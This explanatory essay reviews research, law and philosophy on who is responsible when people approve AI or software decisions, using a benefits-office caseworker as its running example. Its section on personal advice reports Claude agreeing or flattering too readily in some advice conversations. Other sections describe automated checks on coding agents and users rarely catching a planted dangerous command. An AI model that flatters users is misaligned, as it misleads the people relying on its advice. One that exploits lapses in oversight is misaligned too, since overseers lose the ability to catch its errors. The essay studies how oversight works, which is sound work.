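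Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that working with an AI increases human responsibility. Their slider doesn't fully support this, because it measures only the person's share of the blame relative to their partner's. Suppose an observer would give each of two colleagues 40 points of blame on separate scales. On the slider, each gets half, so the score is 50. If the observer would give a person 40 points and an AI only 20, the person's share is 40/60, and the slider shows 67. The person's score rises by 17 points only because the observer blames the AI less than a colleague, not because the observer blames the person more. Participants also couldn't use the slider to blame the bank or the developer, which might otherwise have received much of the blame.

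This result is compatible with Liu and Li's, because they compared an AI that did more with one that did less, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a person in the same role. A reviewer could lose some responsibility as software takes over more of the work and still keep more than if a colleague had taken it over. Carro and Lagnado also found that participants blamed an AI less than a human for the same act.

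### Small stakes and hypothetical cases

In the first die-roll experiment, the real rolls added up to 35 and the highest possible total was 60, so a participant who cheated as much as possible gained 25 cents, and no particular person lost anything. People may be more willing to let a program misreport a die roll than to let it refuse someone help with rent. They may also have more reason to look for an excuse when more is at stake. The effect could therefore be smaller or larger in an office.

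Hüholt and Szech's second study shows that answers to hypothetical questions can mislead. When no donation would follow, 26 percent of people said they would delegate to an AI and 21 percent to a person. When the researchers paid one donation in ten, the figures were 30 and 16 percent. The gap between AI and human was therefore nearly three times as large with real donations, at 14 percentage points instead of 5.

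In the studies by Carro and Lagnado and by Liu and Li, participants judged invented cases and were told what each party had done. At the driver's tribunal, the main dispute would be about what each party did. The caseworker might say that she read the file and agreed with the software, and the office might have no record to confirm or contradict her. A participant also risks nothing by accepting 56 percent of the responsibility for a bank's mistake in an imagined case, but a caseworker who does the same in front of her manager could lose her job.

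## Surveys and records of people using AI

Outside experiments, people use AI for decisions that affect their jobs, their relationships and other people's children. Researchers can't ethically give people wrong advice on most of these decisions, so they interview users or analyse software records. A record can show that a caseworker approved a refusal after 40 seconds, but not whether she felt the decision was hers. She could describe this in an interview, but she might be wrong about how much she had contributed.

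### Feeling more capable with a chatbot

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users of AI chatbots in New York, Singapore and Berlin between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about three of their experiences with AI, then talked to a researcher for about two hours at home or at work. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers, although 40 participants mainly used ChatGPT, a competitor's product.

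Participants most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. Charmaine, who lives in Singapore, used AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings. She said male colleagues had started to take her more seriously, and she credited AI with her higher pay.

Beacock and colleagues use "perceived agency" to mean a general feeling of being capable, as distinct from the sense of agency, which is tied to particular actions. Someone can therefore gain perceived agency while playing a smaller part in each decision. If AI writes more of each email Charmaine sends, she contributes less to it, even if the emails get her more of what she wants. A caseworker with good software might help more claimants in a week while working out fewer of the answers herself.

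The gain could also be partly imaginary, since Charmaine's career might have improved without AI. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge this, and some participants also had doubts. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, had caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Isaac, who used AI often but only to look things up, reported no gain and said he had always felt in control of his life.

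The study had no rating scale and no comparison group, so it can't show how large the gains were or how common they are among other users. Recruiting daily users also weakens one of its main claims, that perceived gains affect how much people use AI more than its errors do. Rhonda, a business owner, kept using her chatbot after it failed to produce a promised presentation ten hours before she met investors. But anyone who gave up AI after a failure like that would not have been a daily user. Researchers would need to follow new users, including those who stop, to find out how much errors matter.

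### Child-welfare workers and wrong risk scores

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker often has to decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced software that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. The software labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a worker who didn't want to investigate one of these needed a supervisor's approval. Because of a fault, the software sometimes read information about a family as zero and displayed the wrong score, though the error was usually small.

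*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 calls where workers were free to decide. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory. They investigated 57 percent of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the other 43 percent. Because the 66 percent includes these wrongly labelled cases, the difference in investigation rates between correctly and wrongly labelled cases must be more than nine points.

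Workers also investigated more often when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The county then provided services in more than half of the investigated cases that should have scored higher and in 15 percent of the other investigated cases, which suggests that workers had good reasons for choosing the cases they did.

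Among cases with the same score, workers investigated a different share when the score was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't merely approving what the software displayed. They didn't ignore it either. Before the software arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. This is good evidence that people can use a machine's output in serious decisions without simply approving it.

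The study doesn't show that the workers noticed the errors. They had information from the call, could look up the family's records, and had learned the job without a score. Someone who forms her own view and gives the score some weight will depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, even if she never suspects a fault. These workers probably worked out much of each decision themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the software arrived would do as well, and the same question applies to a caseworker who has always started from the software's answer.

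Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. That is better than expected, because the software seems to have increased investigations of such cases from 58 to 71 percent, and hiding the label should have undone some of that increase. There may have been too few badly underestimated cases to detect a fall. Or the recalculated scores may have drawn on information that changed after the call, such as who was suspected of harming the child. If investigations produced some of that information, the recalculated scores would agree with the workers' decisions more than they should. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

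The 57 percent isn't an error rate, because a family with a lower score may still need a visit. The data also don't record how the workers felt. Some may have investigated a case because they were worried about the child, and others because they didn't want to ask a supervisor for permission.

### Code review under a target to double output

Software developers submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which colleagues usually review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

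| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase in output. The main estimate by He et al., which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that using AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

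Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, because the company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while its number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share with a written comment fell by nearly half, to 21 percent, but reviewers weren't doing less work, since the number of pull requests with a comment still rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, so the number of such pull requests grew to roughly nine times its earlier level (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11).

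Throughout the period, humans approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Some of these reviewers may have read every line and found nothing wrong, and others may have approved without looking, but the log records both as approvals.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately likely to fix bugs after submitting AI-written code. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. But people reverse a change only when they have found something wrong with it, so code that works today but is hard to maintain next year would not appear in these figures.

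Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code. Compared with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to finish after the first human review. The company seems to have reduced human review generally as output grew.

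Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no signs of AI, and that the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors, so a few very productive people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from AI agents merged faster than human ones, but those from four of the five agents attracted more comments. Agents may get simpler tasks, so a fast merge isn't evidence of careless review.

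People who submit AI-written code have usually had a chance to check it before any reviewer does, but the records don't show whether they read it or consider it their own work.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

AI developers hold much larger records, but any analysis they publish is a study of their own products. Anthropic has published several analyses of Claude Code, an agent that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. In its original default setting, the agent asked for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented.

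Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests out of habit. The 97 percent approval rate can't establish this, because careful users would approve just as many if nearly all the commands were harmless. The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. They stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6 percent of the time, though they had less to lose than people working on their own code. The rejected plans suggest that users pay more attention when deciding what to do, but some may have liked most of a plan and rejected it to get one detail changed.

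Anthropic published these figures to support a new default, which applies to many users from August 2026. Under this default, an automated check reviews each action, and the agent generally asks the user only after the check has blocked something. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this makes the user an "approver". An approval rate measured under the new default would not be comparable with the old 97 percent, because it would leave out the harmless requests.

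Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by Blockchain News, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions and interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figures were over 40 percent and about 9 percent. Experienced users may be keeping control in a different way, by watching for trouble instead of approving every step.

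The rise in interruptions doesn't prove that they checked more. A user who has to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own text reposted by The Greek Courier, points out that some users may have changed a default setting to suit themselves as they got to know the product. A log with no interruptions could come from a user who wasn't watching or from one who watched closely and saw nothing wrong.

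Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to identify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as what code to write.

The percentages, however, count every decision equally, and one choice about how to store customers' data could matter more than ten others. A transcript also shows who stated a decision, but not necessarily who thought of it. If Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks the second, both have contributed, but the method credits only one. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns of a related problem in another of the company's analyses, where a model that has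 to judge every conversation will do so even when it has little evidence.

### Handing over personal decisions

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic analysed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, about 6 percent were requests for personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner. Health and careers each accounted for about a quarter of these requests, and relationships for 12 percent.

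Someone can ask Claude about a job offer, compare its answer with her own view and still make the decision herself. Her view may also influence the answer. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or flatter, in 9 percent of the advice conversations and in 25 percent of those about relationships. A user who gets a sycophantic answer may still make her own choice, but she could mistake Claude's agreement for an independent check on it.

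*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. An AI-based analysis rated each conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with Claude's, or lead her to act against her own values. It rated this potential as severe in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users appeared to send these messages with little or no change, then came back for the next one. They still decided whether to send each message, but they left its wording and timing to Claude.

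The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because they couldn't see what users did afterwards or what they valued. Someone who asks for a script may know what she wants to say and need help only with the wording. In a few conversations, however, users returned to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. One phrase they used was "it wasn't me". These remarks are unusually direct evidence about ownership because nobody had asked for them, but people who were happy with their messages had less reason to come back and say so.

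Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind. These ratings came from people who chose to leave feedback, and they may have left it before they knew the outcome. Researchers would have to ask a user again weeks later to find out whether she still stood by a message. Sharma and colleagues couldn't do this because privacy restrictions limited them to one conversation at a time.

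## Accountability in law and philosophy when a person approves a machine's decision

After a wrong refusal, the driver wants someone to explain it and put it right. The benefits office can point to the caseworker, who saw the recommendation, could have changed it and approved it. Lawmakers often rely on the same idea when they require a person to check what a machine proposes. It works only if four things are true:

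1. The caseworker can understand the output well enough to judge it.
2. She has the time and the authority to change it.
3. She would notice an error, at least often enough to matter.
4. If she lets an error through, she may fairly answer for it.

The first three premises are factual and can be true in one office and false in another. The fourth is moral and depends heavily on the others, because it seems unfair to make her answer for an error she had no means of finding. But the first three don't guarantee the fourth. She might understand the error, have time to correct it and notice it, but approve the refusal because her manager threatened to fire her.

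### What the laws require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of housing support would. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly agreed to it, or when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

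Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't cover a decision in which a caseworker takes a real part. This gives an office a reason to try to avoid the rule by having her click "approve" on everything.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, "OQ", after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the decisions. The German court hearing her case pointed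 out that, if that were right, SCHUFA would not have to explain the decision because it hadn't made one, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumventing Article 22. A low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". So even if a lender's employee signed every refusal, producing the score would still have been an automated decision.

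If an outside supplier runs the benefits office's software and the office confirms nearly every "refuse", the driver can argue that the supplier made the decision. His case is less clear if the office runs the software itself, because he would have to show that the caseworker's approval was too superficial to count. He also can't be sure how much reliance is "strong". The Court took that standard from the German court's description of how lenders use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

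As with the coding agents, a high approval rate wouldn't settle the question, because a careful caseworker would also confirm most refusals if most were correct. The UK's version of the rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, is more direct and treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

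The EU AI Act requires human involvement, rather than giving people rights when it is absent. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) quotes most of Article 14's list of what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

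Another item on the list is that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when it recommends a decision. But people can know about this tendency and still give in to it. Telling the students in Skitka's simulated cockpit to verify every instruction did not reliably help.

Article 14 does not yet apply to the benefits office. The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as benefits decisions to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

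California's new law concerns decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's labor federation sponsored it and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and also covers public employers. If the benefits office were in California, the law wouldn't protect the driver, but it would protect the caseworker if software recommended firing her for closing too few claims.

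Her employer could not rely solely on that recommendation. If it relied "primarily" on the recommendation, a person would have to corroborate the decision. The employer could not use the output if nobody could corroborate it, or if the reviewer found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. It would also have to tell her in writing that it had relied primarily on software and that a human had reviewed the decision. In court, once someone had shown that the employer used such a system, the employer would have to prove either that it hadn't relied primarily on the system or that it had followed the rules. This would help her, because the employer has the records.

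The duty to corroborate is weak because the final text of the bill lets the reviewer corroborate the output using the same data that produced it. An earlier version required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Suppose the office's system failed to record 50 of the claims the caseworker closed. A reviewer who compares the recommendation with the system's records will find that they agree, and the wrong dismissal will pass human review. The reviewer could discover the error by asking the caseworker or looking at her work, but the law lists interviews and work products only as options.

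The three laws cover the premises unevenly:

| | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act Article 14 | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the output | No requirement for reviewers | Overseers must be able to interpret it | No direct requirement |
| Authority to change it | A right to human intervention in some cases | Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse it | The employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds wrong |
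| Noticing errors | No requirement for reviewers | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias | The reviewer must corroborate the output |
| Who has the legal duty | The organisation that controls the data | The system's provider and the organisation using it | The employer |

None of them sets a minimum time for a review, and they place their duties on organisations rather than on the employee who clicks "approve". So the benefits office can be legally accountable to the driver without a caseworker, and if it needs her at all, it is because she might catch mistakes.

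### Oversight policies that assume people can oversee

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that staff be free to override the machine, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them rely on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence mostly suggests they can't do. The policies also do harm by making it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because a human is supposedly there to catch its errors, and by letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to that human.

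Green mainly disputes the third premise. The experiments on checking largely support him, since people often followed wrong recommendations even when they had the means to detect them. But the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County showed that the premise sometimes holds. Those workers had information that the software lacked, and a caseworker without it would have a much harder time catching the software's mistakes.

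Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the justification. For the benefits office, this could mean a trial in which caseworkers handle 200 old claims with known answers, including 20 wrong recommendations. If they caught only three of the wrong recommendations, the office could no longer cite their approval as a safeguard. It would have to improve the software, change how caseworkers use it, or give up the plan.

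One objection is that this standard is one-sided, since caseworkers also make mistakes without software and few offices have ever had to prove that their staff decide claims well. If the office keeps a worse manual process because it can't show that oversight works, more claimants could lose out. The office therefore has good reason to test the manual process on the same 200 claims, but not to assume that caseworkers can catch the software's errors.

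### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over what happened. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

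A later case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when an Uber test car hit her. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, and had stopped putting a second employee in the car.

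The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The board concluded in 2019 that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of safety drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver, initially charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

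This is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. The safety driver could see the road, had a brake and knew that watching was her job, so the first two premises seem true of her. It is much less clear that Uber could reasonably have expected anyone to stay attentive, alone, through hours of driving in which the car rarely needed help. People can object to the outcome because they think she deserved less blame or because they think Uber deserved more. Someone can think she was rightly convicted and still find it wrong that no one at Uber faced charges.

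The same distinction applies to the caseworker. Suppose reading a file properly takes six minutes, and the office expects her to close 30 claims an hour. She can properly read at most ten of them. If the driver's claim is among those she had no time to read, and her manager disciplines her for the wrong refusal, the metaphor fits well, because whoever set the target had already decided that most files would go unread.

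She could still be to blame, for example if she chose to read the easiest third of the claims or never told anyone that the target was impossible. If she had only 50 claims a day and approved them while watching a film, she would be in much the same position as the safety driver.

### Responsibility gaps

In a moral crumple zone, the wrong person is blamed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised the possibility that nobody can fairly be blamed. People are normally responsible for an action only if they have enough knowledge and control of it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. If it then causes harm, neither had the necessary knowledge or control. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas of responsibility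 can't close.

Suppose the benefits software learned from past cases to treat one month of high income as a sign of hidden income. Nobody wrote this rule, the developer doesn't know about it, and the caseworker sees only "refuse" and a line about the high month. The refusal is wrong, but both the developer and the caseworker can plausibly say they couldn't have known why.

A caseworker who approves each of the software's answers doesn't need to predict them, because she sees each one before it takes effect. But seeing an answer gives her the relevant knowledge only if she can tell when it is wrong. If the information on her screen is misleading, or she has only two minutes to decide, approving a refusal puts her name on it but gives her little more control than Matthias's operator has.

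Matthias may also require too much knowledge for responsibility. An office that has measured its software's error rate knows roughly how many wrong answers to expect, but not which ones. It can use this to set aside staff for appeals, check samples or leave irregular earners out of the system. People are often responsible for harms they could not predict individually. For example, a food company can know that it skipped hygiene checks without knowing which customer its contaminated batch will make ill. The responsibility gap remains for kinds of harm that nobody could have expected, which are likely to be rarer.

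### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give two conditions for people to be in control of a machine they don't operate directly. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires at least one designer or user to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

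As Baum and colleagues explain, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Suppose the driver's high month came from a customer who paid him late for three months of work, and the rules allow the office to spread the payment over those months. If the software sees only monthly totals, it recommends "refuse" whether he was paid late or earned more, so it does not track this reason. The caseworker and the software together might still track it if she would find the invoice and change the answer. If she would approve the refusal either way, the two together do not track it.

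Some reasons are closer to an individual decision than others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, such as the need to slow a car down now, from distal ones, such as the driver's plan to get home safely. A system can respond well to proximal reasons but badly to distal ones. The benefits software might apply the monthly limit correctly but fail to account for the purpose of housing support, which is to keep people on low incomes in their homes.

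Such a failure can be hard to see in any one case. Baum and colleagues describe an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for a good reason each time, such as a full diary. Over a week, it turns away students far more often than anyone else, which she would never have accepted. Similarly, each refusal the caseworker approves might be defensible, but over a year the office might refuse delivery drivers much more often than people with steady wages and the same annual income. A manager can find this pattern by comparing refusals by occupation, but the caseworker can't see it from one file.

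Veluwenkamp, whose argument Baum and colleagues discuss, holds that a system is under meaningful human control only if it tracks the reasons that ought to guide people, regardless of what actually motivates them. The manager may want to cut spending, and software that refuses doubtful claims would serve that wish well. But if the software ignored the rules, it would not be under meaningful human control by this standard, even if it did exactly what the manager wanted.

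Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent. The developer may understand only the software and the manager only the housing rules, but the condition requires one person who understands both and accepts responsibility. With proper training, either the caseworker or her manager could be that person, which suggests that the person who approves each decision has no special role in this theory. An office could satisfy both conditions without anyone approving individual claims, and it could fail both even if a caseworker approved every claim.

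### An abundance of responsibility

Kiener thinks AI more often produces an abundance of responsibility than a shortage. His September 2026 paper with Baum and colleagues develops this view for AI agents that take many small actions without asking. Because nobody can usefully approve each action, they argue that a person, whom they call the principal, should set in advance the agent's rules, limits and conditions for asking for help, then inspect the results and revise the rules.

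Baum and colleagues argue that the principal's responsibility comes from her role. A driver has a duty to guard against collisions, and a surgeon against harm during operations, whether or not anything goes wrong. Someone who puts an agent to work likewise accepts a duty to guard against the harms it might cause. If harm occurs anyway, she owes the people affected an answer, even if she did nothing wrong. They call this "strict moral answerability", borrowing "strict" from offences for which the law requires no intention or negligence.

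A person can owe an answer without deserving blame. The manager who configured the benefits software might justify the refusal to the driver by showing that the rules required it. She might instead offer an excuse, admitting that the refusal was wrong but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known about the fault. She might also deny that the software caused the refusal, or argue that the harm was outside her role. If none of these answers works, she owes him an acknowledgement or apology, and may deserve blame. The driver is entitled to an answer even if no one can reconstruct how the software reached its recommendation.

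The philosopher Shoemaker objects that people can answer for something only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If the manager couldn't have foreseen the fault, she had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity: the manager could not have acted on the particular fault, but she could have taken precautions against wrongful refusals in general, and the reasons for those precautions also count against refusing the driver. This reply works well for someone who can choose the precautions, but it gives the caseworker much less to answer for, because she can't change the software, the target or the rules. She can read what she has time to read, report problems and refuse to certify that she has checked files she hasn't opened.

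Baum and colleagues also deny that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that more for one person means less for the others. If the manager ignored complaints and the supplier sold software it had not tested, each can be fully answerable to the driver, and the caseworker may also have to answer for her own part. On the slider that Nyilasy and colleagues used to divide responsibility, giving more to one party left less for the others. Compensation is more like a fixed amount, because if the office owes the driver £900 in missed support, he should receive it only once. Baum and colleagues accept that who must pay is a separate question.

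An abundance of people who must explain the refusal is only a partial reply to Matthias, who was also concerned with whether anyone could justly bear the consequences. A driver may hear careful explanations from three people, none of them at fault, and still have lost his home. Abundance can also make it easier to avoid answering, if the manager sends him to the supplier and the supplier sends him back. Baum and colleagues consider this a manageable problem of deciding who should answer first. An office could help by naming one person to take claimants' questions.

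Their account was designed for a single person in charge of an agent. They say it needs more work before it can cover several people who share oversight, or an institution acting as the principal, and a benefits office involves both. They also warn that written rules and inspection records can create an illusion of control, where people complete the paperwork but nothing changes. The manager would still owe the driver an explanation, and "we followed our oversight procedure" would be a poor one.

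### Whether a weak feeling of agency excuses

The caseworker might sincerely tell the tribunal that she never felt she was deciding anything. In *Rethinking personhood and agency*, Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026) point to evidence that people tend to feel less agency when they see an AI as more of an agent, even if their actual control stays the same.

That evidence is also why the feeling alone is a weak excuse. If she understood the claim, had ten minutes to read it and could have changed the answer, she had the knowledge and control that responsibility usually requires. A screen that made the answer look certain may have made her feel like a bystander, but she still had that knowledge and control. If the feeling excused her, an office could reduce its staff's responsibility by giving the software a name and a friendly voice.

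People with a genuine excuse sometimes also feel little control over what they do, as may have been true of those coerced into giving shocks in Caspar and colleagues' experiments. If coercion excuses someone, it does so because of the pressure she was under, even if she felt fully in control. The caseworker's weak feeling of control may similarly be a clue that something was wrong with her job. The tribunal should then look for the cause, such as a target she couldn't meet or a "change" button she couldn't use without her manager's permission.

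The feeling could also reduce her control indirectly. If she stops opening files because the decisions no longer seem to be hers, she will miss errors she could have caught. Whether that excuses her depends on how hard it would have been to keep checking. She has a much stronger excuse if she has approved 225 claims a day for two years, under a manager who questions every change she makes, than if she gradually stopped checking over a few quiet afternoons. Her manager also bears more responsibility in the first case.
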